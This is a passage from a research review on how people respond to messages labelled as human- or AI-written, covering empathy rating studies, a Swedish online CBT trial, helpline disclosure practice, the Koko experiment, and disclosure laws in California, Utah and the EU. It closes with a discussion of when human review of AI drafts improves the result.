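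Much of the evidence on how people respond to a reply labeled as human or AI comes from *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025), which reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. Each participant shared an emotional experience of their own and received a reply. An AI wrote every reply and only the label changed, so the studies isolate the label's effect but can't show how a human-written reply would have compared.

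In the first study, 725 participants waited 60 seconds while another participant or an AI supposedly wrote to them. Those who thought the writer was human rated the reply 0.34 standard deviations more empathic and felt more shared warmth and trust, by 0.43 standard deviations. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, a student project at Stanford (Zhao, 2025), repeated the study with a newer model and found an effect of 0.47 among 272 people. The AI label seems to lower ratings, but a well-written reply can still score high. Zhao's participants gave average ratings of about 9.2 out of 10 with the human label and 8.5 with the AI label.

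The penalty depends on what the message is meant to offer. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* describes a study in which Rubin and colleagues had the AI emphasise either understanding the person, sharing their feelings or caring about them. Replies that showed understanding scored almost the same whether they were labelled as human or AI, but the other two kinds scored higher with a human label. This makes sense because an accurate account of someone's problem is useful whoever wrote it, but "my heart aches for you" is a claim about the writer's own feelings.

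Messages written with a copilot are part human and part AI. Rubin and colleagues found that, among participants who thought a person had replied, those who suspected AI help rated the reply as less empathic. The suspicion may not have caused the lower ratings, because participants could have suspected AI help after finding a reply hollow. Zhao found no clear effect of suspicion, though in a much smaller sample.

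Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, provide better evidence because they assigned the labels themselves. They told readers that medical advice came from a human, an AI, or a human with AI. Compared with the human label, the AI label lowered empathy ratings by 0.27 standard deviations and the mixed label by 0.26, so mentioning a human alongside the AI made almost no difference. That is discouraging for a counsellor who rewrites half of every AI draft. But the mixed label didn't explain who had done what, and a more informative one might work better.

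| | Who rated the texts | Advantage of AI wording | Penalty for AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howcroft and colleagues | Onlookers | 0.87 | Not tested |
| Festor and colleagues, second experiment | Onlookers | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Reis and colleagues | Readers of sample advice | Not tested | 0.27 |
| Rubin and colleagues, first study | Recipients | Not tested | 0.34 |
| Zhao | Recipients | Not tested | 0.47 |

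The effects are all in standard deviations. The penalty is somewhat larger among recipients, as one would expect if people care more about who comforts them than about who comforts a stranger. But the table can't prove this explanation, because the studies differ in too many other ways.

Ratings also don't fully predict what people choose. Rubin and colleagues offered participants an immediate AI reply or a later one from a person, and many chose to wait. They expected a person to understand them better, care more and make them feel less lonely. Some would even wait for a person to read their story without replying. The science magazine Nautilus reports that 40% were willing to wait up to two years. Participants in an online study can say this without having to wait, so the figure is better evidence of how strongly they feel than of what they would do. *People choose to receive human empathy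 despite rating AI empathy higher* found the same split between ratings and choices. At a helpline, however, a client in danger may not be able to wait even ten minutes for a person.

### Why the label changes what a message means

A careful apology is evidence of remorse because someone who is sorry will usually make the effort to find the words, and someone who is indifferent usually won't. If AI makes a careful apology easy for anyone to write, the apology is much weaker evidence.

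Psychologists can express the strength of this evidence as a signal-validity score:

$$V=\frac{P(\text{message}\mid\text{warm})}{P(\text{message}\mid\text{warm})+P(\text{message}\mid\text{cold})}$$

The two probabilities are the chances that a warm person and a cold person would send the message. A score of 1 means only a warm person would send it, 0 means only a cold person would, and 0.5 means both are equally likely to, so the recipient learns nothing about which kind of person sent it. In an invented example, a warm person has a 60% chance of writing a thoughtful apology unaided and a cold person has a 10% chance. The score is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1) = 0.86. With AI help, the chances might be 80% and 60%. The score then falls to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6) = 0.57, so the recipient learns less about the sender from the apology, though it may be better written.

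Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, tested this idea in two experiments. In the first, 119 people imagined that they had worked with a friend, John, on plans for a neighbourhood fair, which then drew harsh criticism. John sent a message that either apologised or blamed them. Some participants also saw a note that AI had helped write parts of it. All participants rated how likely a warm person and a cold person would be to communicate like this, and the researchers calculated the score from these ratings. Without the note, the apology scored 0.75 and the blame 0.39. With it, both scored 0.50, so participants could not tell from either message whether John was warm or cold.

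In the second experiment, 280 people directly rated how warm John seemed on a scale from 1 to 7. The experiment also added messages in which he thanked them or bragged.

| John's message | No note | Note about AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Brag | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The note made John seem much less warm when he apologised or said thanks, but had no clear effect when he bragged or blamed someone. Khadpe and colleagues say that AI help makes blame seem less cold, but the evidence is weak, since chance could explain the small rises in warmth for brags and blame.

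This pattern counts against the simpler explanation that people distrust anything involving AI, because that distrust should have made John seem colder whatever he wrote. But people who saw the note also rated him as less competent (4.09 against 4.70), with no clear difference between types of message, so there was some general penalty. When asked why John had used AI, participants most often said he needed help finding the words. Very few took it as a sign that he didn't care. Participants seem to have accepted that he might be sorry, but they couldn't judge how sorry he was.

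The drop for the apology is about 1.3 standard deviations, several times the size of the penalties in the empathy studies. This may be partly because participants were judging a friend's character rather than a stranger's text. But John was imaginary, and people might be more or less forgiving of a real friend.

Neither experiment varied how much effort John had made, so the link to effort is still an inference. Someone who spends an hour revising an apology with an AI may work harder than someone who quickly writes two lines alone. If recipients value effort, those who could see that hour of work should be nearly as impressed as they would be by an unaided apology. Khadpe and colleagues propose testing tools that reveal this kind of effort.

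*Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) extends this explanation by proposing that people take genuine empathy as a sign of future closeness and commitment, and low-effort or outsourced empathy as a weaker sign. A friend who stays up late writing to you, for example, will probably also help you move house. This would explain why an AI label reduces the value people place on sharing and caring but not on understanding. It also suggests that the penalty should be smaller when recipients expect little personal commitment, as with written feedback on exercises from a therapist they have never met.

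### A nine-week trial with true and false labels

Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026), in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, tested the effect of the label in nearly the same setting. Swedish patients who feared and avoided social situations took a nine-week online course of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which people learn to question anxious thoughts and gradually face what they fear. Most also received written feedback on their exercises about once a week. The researchers planned to recruit 480 patients but stopped at 263, whom they randomly assigned to six groups.

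| What patients received | Who they were told wrote the feedback | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Course with AI feedback | An AI | 44 |
| Course with AI feedback | A person | 44 |
| Course with human feedback | A person | 45 |
| Course with human feedback | An AI | 43 |
| Course without feedback | – | 44 |
| Waiting list | – | 43 |

Everyone had agreed in advance that the researchers might mislead them about parts of the treatment. Thirteen therapists wrote the human feedback, ten of them psychology students near the end of their clinical training. The therapists knew that some patients would think an AI had written their feedback, but not which patients. OpenAI models drafted the AI feedback, and a licensed psychologist checked every message before it was sent but ended up changing none.

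Before the trial, all applicants rated the treatment's credibility twice, once imagining feedback from a human therapist and once imagining it from an AI. The average rating was 35.0 for the human and 30.0 for the AI, a difference of 0.72 standard deviations, and 74% of applicants found the human version more credible.

The main outcome was a social anxiety questionnaire scored from 0 to 68, with higher scores meaning worse symptoms. Patients began at around 40. By the end, those who took the course in any form scored 13.6 points lower than those on the waiting list, a large improvement. Patients with AI feedback ended an estimated 1.15 points worse than those with human feedback, a small difference that could easily be due to chance.

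A small trial can miss a real difference between two treatments, so a result that chance could explain doesn't prove that they are equally good. The researchers therefore set out to show non-inferiority, meaning that AI feedback is at most slightly worse than human feedback. They set the margin at 0.30 standard deviations, or 3.32 points. The whole 95% confidence interval for the difference (roughly the range of values compatible with the data) had to lie below 3.32, but it ran from −3.62 to 5.91. AI feedback could be better than human feedback by more than the margin or worse by nearly twice the margin, so the trial showed neither that it is non-inferior nor that it is inferior.

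Stopping early made this outcome likely, because with 263 patients the trial had only about a 50–60% chance of passing the test it was designed for. Many patients also dropped out, and only 96 of the 176 in the feedback groups completed the final questionnaire. Among those 96, the estimated disadvantage of AI feedback was 3.12 points. The 1.15-point estimate is probably more reliable because it also uses the weekly answers of patients who later left, but it relies on assumptions about how they would have done had they stayed.

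The researchers registered the trial publicly on 9 April 2026, the month recruitment ended, so readers can't use the registration to check that nobody changed the outcome or the margin after seeing results. They have to trust the paper's statement that the margin was set in advance. There is no sign that anyone changed it, and a researcher who wanted to make the AI look good is unlikely to have chosen a margin that it failed to meet. Carlbring declared receiving fees from OpenAI within the past three years.

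Being told that an AI wrote the feedback made no detectable difference to patients' symptoms. Those told this ended 0.73 points better than those told a person wrote it, with an interval from 5.52 points better to 4.06 points worse. What patients were told also made no detectable difference to their weekly ratings of therapeutic alliance, which is the bond between client and therapist and their agreement on goals and tasks. The actual source of the feedback had no detectable effect on alliance either, and it didn't seem to matter whether patients had been told the truth.

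However, many patients doubted what they had been told. After treatment, they rated who they thought had written their feedback, from 0 (certainly an AI) to 100 (certainly a human). Those who had AI feedback but were told it was human averaged 34.8, so they leaned towards the correct answer. Only patients who had human feedback and were told so averaged above 50. This disbelief would have limited the labels' effect, though the ratings may not match what patients believed during treatment.

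A more basic problem is that the feedback had no detectable benefit. Patients who took the course without feedback did about as well as those who got it, although only 20 of the 44 completed the final questionnaire. If feedback adds little to this course, even poor AI feedback could have looked as good as a therapist's. Hlynsson and colleagues acknowledge this but still suggest that the main barrier to AI-supported treatment may be people's expectations rather than its results. Their data are consistent with that conclusion but too weak to support it firmly.

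### Ratings on the day and results after nine weeks

An AI label reliably lowers ratings in the rating studies but had no visible effect on patients in the trial. These results may be compatible, because the trial doesn't rule out a harm as large as the rating penalty. The penalty of 0.34 standard deviations in Rubin and colleagues' first study would be about 3.8 points on the anxiety questionnaire, and the interval for the label's effect on patients extends to 4.06 points.

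Even so, there are good reasons to expect some difference. In a rating study, the label is fresh in people's minds and the message is all they have to judge. The Swedish patients had nine weeks of exercises to do, and the feedback was a small part of their treatment. Someone may find a message a little cold and still do the exercise it recommends. Feedback on homework also depends mostly on understanding what the patient wrote, which is the aspect of empathy that an AI label harms least.

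Beliefs about a treatment can still affect symptoms. Hlynsson and colleagues cite a trial of a drug for social anxiety in which patients who thought they were taking a placebo responded less than a third as often as those who knew they had the real drug. People may have had weaker expectations of AI feedback, or experience may have corrected their expectations. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* mentions a study in which opening up during a 25-minute conversation helped people whether they believed they were talking to a person or an AI.

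The trial's participants may also have been unusually tolerant of AI. The recruitment material mentioned it, so people who strongly objected could choose not to apply. A helpline that introduces a copilot can't recruit only clients who are comfortable with it. Dropout doesn't seem to explain the result, because about half of the patients in each label group answered the final question about authorship.

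Close relationships could show the opposite pattern, with little harm at first and more later. If people value empathy because it predicts how someone will behave, the damage would come when the prediction fails, for example when a partner who sent beautiful apologies keeps repeating the offence. A study that collects a single rating, or follows a nine-week course with a stranger, can't detect that damage. After the trial, the researchers offered to tell patients who had really written their feedback, and only about 20% wanted to know, but most people would want to know who wrote a partner's apology.

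## When and how to disclose AI involvement

A helpline that uses an AI copilot has to decide now what to tell its clients, without waiting for later trials of AI labels. If it says nothing, most clients will probably assume that a person wrote every word.

The helpline first has to decide how much AI help to mention. A good test is whether a client who isn't told would be mistaken about something they care about. This is better than mentioning everything, including spelling correction, because nearly every message would then carry a notice and clients would learn little from any of them. It is also better than mentioning only the messages an AI sends by itself, since a client could then read a whole conversation of AI drafts without knowing. The table applies this test to a helpline, but the suggested notices are untested judgements.

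| What the AI did | What the client could get wrong | Suggested notice |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected spelling | Nothing important | None |
| Summarised earlier chats | Who or what has read their messages | A general notice before the chat |
| Drafted a reply that the counsellor rewrote | Who chose some of the words | A general notice, and a truthful answer if the client asks |
| Drafted a reply that the counsellor sent unchanged | Who chose all of the words | The same, and perhaps a label on the message |
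| Sent a reply by itself | Whether a person was there at all | A label on the message |

People other than the client may also need to know that AI was involved. In advance care planning, relatives may read an AI-written summary years later, so the notice has to stay with the document.

Timing affects whether a client can refuse AI help. A label on each message comes too late for someone who wanted none, while a single notice at the start is easy to forget. The client also needs an alternative, such as a counsellor writing without the copilot, though replies may take longer if the counsellor has three chats open. A client whose only alternative is no reply has no real choice, even if they know about the AI.

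### Labels on messages from a doctor

The wording of a notice matters too, and the best evidence on it comes from Duke University Health System in North Carolina. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) reports a late-2023 survey in which members of a patient advisory committee imagined writing to their doctor and rated the reply. The message concerned a routine prescription refill, a side effect of a medicine or a scan that might show cancer. Either doctors or GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, had written the reply, which came with a note naming the doctor as the author, a note naming an AI, or no note.

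This gave 18 combinations, some with false labels. The 1,455 respondents received up to three surveys, one per topic, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5.

| Comparison | Difference in satisfaction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI text against doctors' text | 0.30 higher | 0.23 to 0.37 |
| AI label against human label | 0.13 lower | 0.05 to 0.22 |
| AI label against no label | 0.09 lower | 0.01 to 0.17 |

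The AI's replies also scored 0.43 points higher on how cared for respondents felt. These replies were longer and more detailed than the doctors', which probably explains part of the difference. The effects of text and label appeared to add up, so a clinic that switched from unlabelled doctors' replies to labelled AI replies could expect satisfaction to rise by about 0.21 points (0.30 − 0.09). Most respondents were satisfied regardless of the label: 78% with the AI label, 81% with no label and 82% with the human label.

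The researchers had expected patients to accept AI more readily for a refill than for a possible cancer, but found no such pattern. They acknowledge that their sample may have been too small to show one. Their respondents were also only imagining the scan, and someone actually waiting to hear about a tumour might care much more about who wrote the reply.

Respondents were about as satisfied with unlabelled messages as with messages labelled as the doctor's. Cavalier and colleagues suggest that people assume a human wrote a message unless told otherwise, though the survey didn't ask respondents what they had assumed. If the suggestion is right, leaving an AI message unlabelled has much the same effect as falsely claiming that the doctor wrote it.

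In a follow-up survey, 893 of the respondents ranked five ways of disclosing AI help. The largest share, 33%, ranked the shortest statement first: "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." The researchers reported that Duke was adopting it.

This wording is pleasant but vague. "Automated tools" could mean a spellchecker, and "written by Dr. T." is misleading if the AI wrote the message and the doctor changed nothing. The team drafted all five statements partly to keep patients comfortable, so a high ranking doesn't show that a statement informs them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) mainly concern AI that deals with people directly. They reject similarly vague signals, such as calling a chatbot an "assistant", and blanket notices that a website's services use AI.

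A clinic could write "An AI drafted this message, and Dr T. read and approved it", which is just as short and much clearer. Patients might like it less. The 0.13-point loss came from a label that named the AI as the author, so it may not apply to either of these mixed labels.

### When a client asks

Some clients raise the subject themselves. Shah and colleagues examined 75,777 conversations at the Indian WhatsApp helpline between May 2024 and March 2025, all with human counsellors who had no AI assistance. Using a language model, they identified 1,157 conversations (1.5%) in which the client suspected that an AI was involved. The share rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025.

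Suspicion could be more common than this, because the model was instructed to ignore ambiguous questions such as "Are you real?" and could not count clients who wondered but didn't ask. But some clients may have been asking about the helpline's automated welcome messages. In nearly half of the cases, nothing the counsellor did had clearly prompted the question. In the rest, the counsellor had left questions unanswered, repeated phrases, sounded impersonal or taken a long time to reply.

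Among the suspicious clients, 21.5% explicitly wanted a human, only two people preferred an AI, and most of the others took no clear position. These figures cover only clients who were already suspicious, so they don't measure how many of all the helpline's clients would object to a copilot.

Counsellors usually reassured the client that they were human, but in 182 cases they steered the conversation back to the client's problem without answering.

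| What the client did next | After reassurance (975 cases) | After avoidance (182 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Became less suspicious | 54.8% | 0% |
| Moved on | 27.6% | 47.8% |
| Kept pressing | 13.2% | 16.5% |
| Ended the conversation | 3.4% | 31.3% |
| Became hostile | 1.0% | 4.4% |

Clients were about nine times as likely to leave after avoidance, but the avoidance may not have been the main reason. In 133 of the 182 cases, the model recorded unanswered questions as the likely trigger for the suspicion, so many of these conversations may already have been going badly. Human raters who labelled a sample agreed only moderately on how clients had reacted. Even so, dodging a direct question is a poor way to keep someone's trust, and the data show no benefit from it.

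One client in these conversations asked, "Seriously please don't lie I don't want ai". The counsellors could truthfully answer, as one wrote, "I assure you; this is not ai!" A counsellor who sends a copilot's drafts can't truthfully say that. "I am a real person" would still be true, but it would mislead a client who wants to know who is choosing the words.

A counsellor with a copilot could reply: "I'm a person, and I'm reading what you write. Software suggests wording to me, and I decide what to send. I can switch it off for our chat." The helpline then has to make sure counsellors read the messages and can switch the software off. Nobody has tested whether this answer reassures clients as well as a plain denial did.

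Counsellors need such an answer before the copilot arrives, because they would otherwise keep giving their usual reassurances out of habit, even though these would now be lies. The copilot shouldn't draft the answer freely, because if its developers trained it on the helpline's old conversations, it could reproduce denials that were true when counsellors wrote them.

### The Koko experiment

Koko, a service where people ask strangers for emotional support and offer it in return, was at the center of an early public dispute over disclosing AI use. Much in that dispute depends on details that a short account leaves out. In October 2022, Koko briefly let supporters request drafts from GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, and then edit, send or reject them.

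Koko's co-founder Rob Morris described the experiment, which covered about 30,000 messages, in a Twitter thread, *We provided mental health support to about 4,000 people* (2023). He reported that recipients rated the AI-assisted messages significantly higher than messages people wrote alone, and that response times halved. Koko still withdrew the feature quickly. Morris wrote, "Once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine, it didn't work."

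Many readers concluded that Koko had hidden the AI from people in distress and told them afterwards. In an interview for Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, Morris said that by "people" he had meant himself and his team. By his account, users learned about the AI when they joined, and each assisted message carried the note "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns* (2023) reports that he also considered specific consent unnecessary because users had signed the standard user agreement. This defence is weak because few people read such agreements, and people seeking help in distress are especially unlikely to.

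If Morris's later account is right, recipients rated labelled messages highly and only the staff found them "kind of sterile", so the experiment doesn't show that disclosure ruined the messages for recipients. But it doesn't show that labels are harmless either, because the thread doesn't give average ratings or explain how Koko chose which messages to compare. Some recipients may also have overlooked the label or not understood what "Koko Bot" had done.

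Koko did not have an ethics board review the experiment. The psychiatrist John Torous told Gizmodo that anyone who goes beyond standard care should be extremely cautious and "overly disclose", particularly with vulnerable people. Someone might accept an AI-assisted reply and still object to being part of a test, so labeling the message doesn't settle this concern.

### Arguments for and against disclosure

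Cavalier and colleagues favour disclosure even though it slightly lowered satisfaction. They argue that the source of medical information is relevant to a patient's care, and that hiding it would worsen the imbalance of power between patients and clinicians. Respect for autonomy also supports disclosure, because people can't accept or refuse AI help they don't know about. The argument is particularly strong for relational tasks.

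However, disclosure can make people less satisfied with a message that is otherwise just as good. The loss was small at Duke but much larger for the apology in Khadpe and colleagues' experiments, so a sender can't count on a small one. Even a large loss is a poor reason not to disclose, because a sender who stays silent is hiding something that matters to recipients who would value the message much less if they knew how it was written. A sender who expects such a reaction can write the message without AI.

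This reply is less convincing in a crisis. If a notice led even a few suicidal clients to close the chat, it could do more harm than saying nothing. Neither the Duke study nor the helpline study tested a notice about a copilot on real clients, so the size of this risk is unknown. A cautious helpline could show a one-sentence notice beside the counsellor's first message, instead of making clients read and accept a page of terms, and then track whether more people leave.

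Frequent notices also lose their effect. The European Commission calls this "banner blindness" and recommends fitting notices to the context. Yet people can miss a rare notice too. In Festor and colleagues' first experiment, nearly a third of readers couldn't recall what the instructions said about authorship. A service could use a general notice for routine help and save labels for messages that no person approved, where a client's mistake about authorship would be most serious.

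Mixed authorship is harder to disclose because a counsellor may keep one sentence of a draft, delete two and add another, and no short label can describe that accurately. Reis and colleagues also found that mentioning a human alongside the AI barely reduced the penalty. A notice can stay accurate by describing the process instead of who wrote what. "A counsellor reads and approves every message, and some begin as AI drafts" is true however much the counsellor rewrites, provided that the counsellor really reads them.

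A more detailed disclosure isn't necessarily better. Cavalier and colleagues discuss the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby's concern that simply telling patients AI is involved may mean little to them, while explaining the technology and its risks may overwhelm them. A sensible compromise is to give everyone one plain sentence and offer a fuller explanation to anyone who wants it. Most people mainly need to know whether a person has read their message and how to reach that person without the AI.

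The Duke researchers also consider letting each patient choose how much to hear about AI, which they call ethically reasonable but difficult in practice. A clinic could ask once, when a patient signs up for online messages, but a helpline with anonymous clients would have to ask every time. Asking people whether they want to know about AI also tells them that the service may use it, so they can only choose how much more to hear.

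### The law when a person sends an AI draft

Lawmakers have concentrated on AI that communicates with people directly. The law is much less demanding when a person sends what an AI wrote.

| Rule | Who or what it covers | If a person sends an AI draft |
|---|---|---|
| California, AB 3030 | Health providers that use generative AI for messages about a patient's health | No notice if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message |
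| Utah, mental health chatbot law | Chatbots that hold therapy-like conversations | Not covered |
| European Union, Article 50(1) of the AI Act | AI systems that interact directly with people | No notice if a person has properly reviewed and sent the message |

Since January 2025, the California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) has required hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to say when generative AI produced a message about a patient's health, and to explain how to reach a human. The notice must be at the top of a letter or email, visible throughout an online chat, and spoken at the start and end of a phone call. Messages about appointments and bills need no notice.

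AB 3030's exemption for reviewed messages covers the typical copilot. A doctor who reads an AI draft about a test result and sends it unchanged doesn't have to mention the AI, but the clinic must disclose it if only an unlicensed receptionist checks the draft. Unless a volunteer crisis line counts as one of the listed health providers, AB 3030 doesn't require it to tell clients about the AI, even if nobody reviews the drafts.

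The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2024) describes a more informative rule that the state considered, a label telling patients both that AI generated a message and that a human reviewed it. The enacted law instead exempts such messages from disclosure. The board's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) confirms that the state's Medical Practice Act doesn't require doctors to notify patients specifically about AI either.

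A later California bill, SB 903, would have required clear disclosure and the client's consent before AI recorded or transcribed a therapy session, according to *California AI therapy bot ban heads to governor's desk* (Becker's Behavioral Health). The state senate passed it unanimously, but LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records that the governor vetoed it on 30 September 2026.

The Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025), which took effect in May 2025, requires a mental health chatbot to identify itself as an AI before someone first uses it, again if they return after more than seven days, and whenever they ask. The state can fine a supplier up to $2,500 for each violation. But the law defines generative AI as working "with limited or no human oversight" and covers only chatbots that converse with the user. It doesn't cover a copilot that drafts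 replies for a counsellor, because the counsellor oversees the copilot and the client never converses with it. The chatbot law therefore gives clients no right to an answer if they ask a counsellor about a copilot. Utah also has a general AI disclosure law for consumer transactions and regulated services, which Mondaq, a legal news site, reports will run until July 2027.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide AI systems to design them so that people know when they are interacting with one. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this requirement does not cover customer service staff who use AI to help them communicate. A service that mixes AI and human replies must disclose the AI-generated ones unless human staff have "properly reviewed and sent" them as the main participants in the conversation.

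A human's ability to step in isn't enough to remove the need for disclosure. If a helpline sent each AI draft after thirty seconds unless the counsellor stopped it, the helpline would probably have to tell clients. The guidelines also call for reminders during long conversations in which people may be distressed, and an answer whenever someone asks whether they are dealing with an AI. These are good standards for a copilot too, even where the law doesn't require them.

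The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the European Commission said the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, once the translations were ready. By November, its web page for the *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) described them as adopted and offered the translations.

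Other parts of Article 50 do little to inform the recipient of a private message. One requires providers to mark AI-generated text so that software can detect it, with an exception for standard editing, but a client reading a WhatsApp message won't see the mark. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, reports that systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Another part requires visible labels, but only on AI text published to inform the public on matters of public interest.

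None of these rules requires someone to disclose that they used AI to write an apology to their partner if they send the message themselves. The AI Act exempts people from its duties for users when their use is purely personal, but it doesn't exempt the companies that provide the software. An AI agent that messages the partner by itself should therefore identify itself and the person it acts for.

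California's exemption and the EU guidelines both treat human review as a substitute for disclosure. Review can catch a wrong dose or a tactless sentence, but the recipient may still be mistaken about who wrote the message. The legislator behind AB 3030 worried that patients struggle to understand who they are communicating with, and reviewing the draft doesn't solve that problem. The law also doesn't define "read and reviewed", so the exemption may cover a doctor who skims drafts as well as one who considers every sentence.

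## Human review, responsibility and the helper's skills

Human approval is a real check only if the reviewer would have stopped a bad draft. A record of approvals can't show this, because an approval looks the same whether the counsellor weighed every word of the AI draft or never read it. If 50 of every 1,000 drafts would do some harm (an invented figure), a counsellor who sends all 1,000 unread still makes the right decision 950 times. In the Swedish anxiety trial, the psychologist who checked the AI's feedback changed none of it, which could mean that the messages were good or that the checking was hasty.

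A helpline can learn more by testing its counsellors in a practice version of the software. It could mix in drafts with known faults, such as one that doesn't address a mention of pills, and count how many the counsellors catch. The test should resemble a real shift, because counsellors will catch more faults with one chat open and a warning that some drafts are faulty than they would on a busy evening.

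### What a reviewer needs

Reviewers first need time. Reading a 60-word draft takes about 15 seconds, and judging it takes longer because the counsellor has to remember what the client said. If a helpline introduces a copilot so that each counsellor can take an extra chat, that chat uses up the time needed to review the drafts.

Attention can fail even when there is enough time. After a long run of good drafts, people expect the next one to be good too, and it is hard to notice what a fluent reply leaves out. Having more suggestions to choose from can make this worse. In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (Sim, Lee and Choo, 2025), software showed peer supporters three suggestions after each client message. An experienced counsellor who watched the recordings warned that reading all three, judging whether they fitted and rewording them could confuse a supporter who had to answer quickly.

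A reviewer also has to be competent enough to recognise a bad reply. *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (Louie, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes a participant with experience of addiction cases who was practising on a simulated father with a history of substance abuse. The AI's feedback kept recommending empathy, but the participant thought the man's family was the priority and would have called child protection services. Someone without that experience might well have accepted the advice. Many supporters have little preparation. One volunteer interviewed in Singapore for *I Said Things I Needed to Hear Myself* (2025) had joined through a church, screened only by a "chit-chat session".

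A reviewer's need for independent information is easier to overlook. Another of Louie and colleagues' participants rejected the AI's comment that they had assumed how the patient felt, because the patient had told them directly. They could spot the mistake because they had held the conversation themselves. A supervisor who reads only an AI summary before approving an AI draft has no independent information, and won't notice if both omit the pills.

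Finally, the reviewer must be free to refuse. A counsellor may have the right to discard any draft, but that right is hard to use if writing a reply from scratch leaves another client waiting or breaks a response-time target. Staff may also be able to reject bad drafts but have no influence over a tool that keeps producing them. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Social Work Practice* (Borah, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), a national survey of American social workers, found that 42.1% of the 1,093 who answered the question had no role in decisions about adopting AI at work.

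### AI drafts in doctors' inboxes

Hospitals and clinics have studied AI-drafted replies more than helplines have. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) mapped 366 American studies of messages between patients and clinicians, without pooling their results into one estimate. Of these, 35 covered AI-drafted replies, and most of those used simulated or anonymised messages. The live pilots mainly added GPT-4 to the inbox of Epic, a widely used medical records system.

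Clinicians in the live pilots rarely used the AI drafts and nearly always had to edit those they did use. The drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies. Measured time savings were inconsistent, yet many clinicians felt less burdened. Correcting a draft may feel easier than writing a reply from scratch, even if it takes just as long. But clinics don't have good evidence that AI drafts will save each doctor an hour a day.

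The low use is mildly reassuring because it shows that clinicians were able to reject drafts, though not whether they rejected the right ones. A doctor can shorten a reply and make it warmer without correcting a wrong dose, so edit rates, including those at the Indian helpline, are a poor measure of how many errors people catch. The studies documented invented facts, incoherent passages and misread clinical details, and some clinicians worried about relying on the drafts too much. The review doesn't report what share of the errors clinicians caught, which a clinic would most need to know before treating their approval as a safeguard.

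Clinicians accepted more drafts when the AI had better context, such as the doctor's latest assessment and plan. But better drafts may make reviewing worse, because reviewers who see fewer errors get less practice at finding them and are more tempted to stop looking. Guo and colleagues' last search was in September 2025, so clinicians may now use drafts more often than they did in the pilots.

### Problems that peer supporters missed

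Sim, Lee and Choo's experiment shows that a lot can depend on who is judging. Twelve trained peer supporters in Singapore each chatted for about half an hour with a client simulated by GPT-4o. After each client message, they saw three suggestions: a question to encourage reflection, an empathetic response, and some reassurance or guidance. Nine of the supporters used the suggestions at least once. They slightly altered a suggestion 21 times, combined several nine times and used one unchanged only six times.

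Six mental health professionals then watched two recordings each. They praised some of the supporters' paraphrasing and encouragement, but often found that supporters gave advice before understanding the problem. Several supporters had said they avoided giving advice. The experts were especially concerned when a supporter rushed to solutions after a possible sign of risk, such as the client's wish to "escape from all these". In another chat, the supporter seemed to take the client's agreement as progress, but the expert suspected that the client was trying to please.

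In three of the chats, supporters also passed over an AI suggestion that an expert thought was more suitable than what they wrote. A person with the final say can therefore reject good help as well as bad, as the players in the chip-trading game may have done.

The study doesn't quite show that professionals should review everything. The experts were watching a recording, with no client waiting for them to type, so they might have missed some of the same cues if they had been in the supporters' place. Only one expert reviewed each recording, so nobody knows whether a second would have made the same criticisms. The simulated client was also a poor stand-in for a person in distress. One expert called it "too perfect", and another thought it was implausibly easy to calm.

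Sim and colleagues don't treat the experts' opinions as the correct answer, because peer support has different aims from therapy. One supporter wrote, "I am just like you too", which an expert found disconnected from the client's low mood. But shared experience is the main thing a peer has to offer, and some clients would welcome the remark.

The study does show that an outside observer with different training notices different things. A helpline could have a supervisor read a sample of finished chats. That would be too late to help those clients, but it could reveal habits that the counsellor and the copilot share, such as rushing to coping techniques. A counsellor reviewing the copilot's drafts alone would probably never notice a fault they share.

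### When a reviewer improves the result

Research on other tasks gives some idea of when adding a human helps. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

Whether people and AI did better together depended on which was more accurate alone. In one experiment on identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time and people 55%. Together they reached 69%, so relying on the AI alone would have been more accurate.

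A simple calculation shows why this happens. Let *a* be the share of drafts that are good, *s* the share of bad drafts that the reviewer fixes, and *f* the share of good drafts that the reviewer spoils. Review increases the number of good messages if

$$(1-a)\,s > a\,f$$

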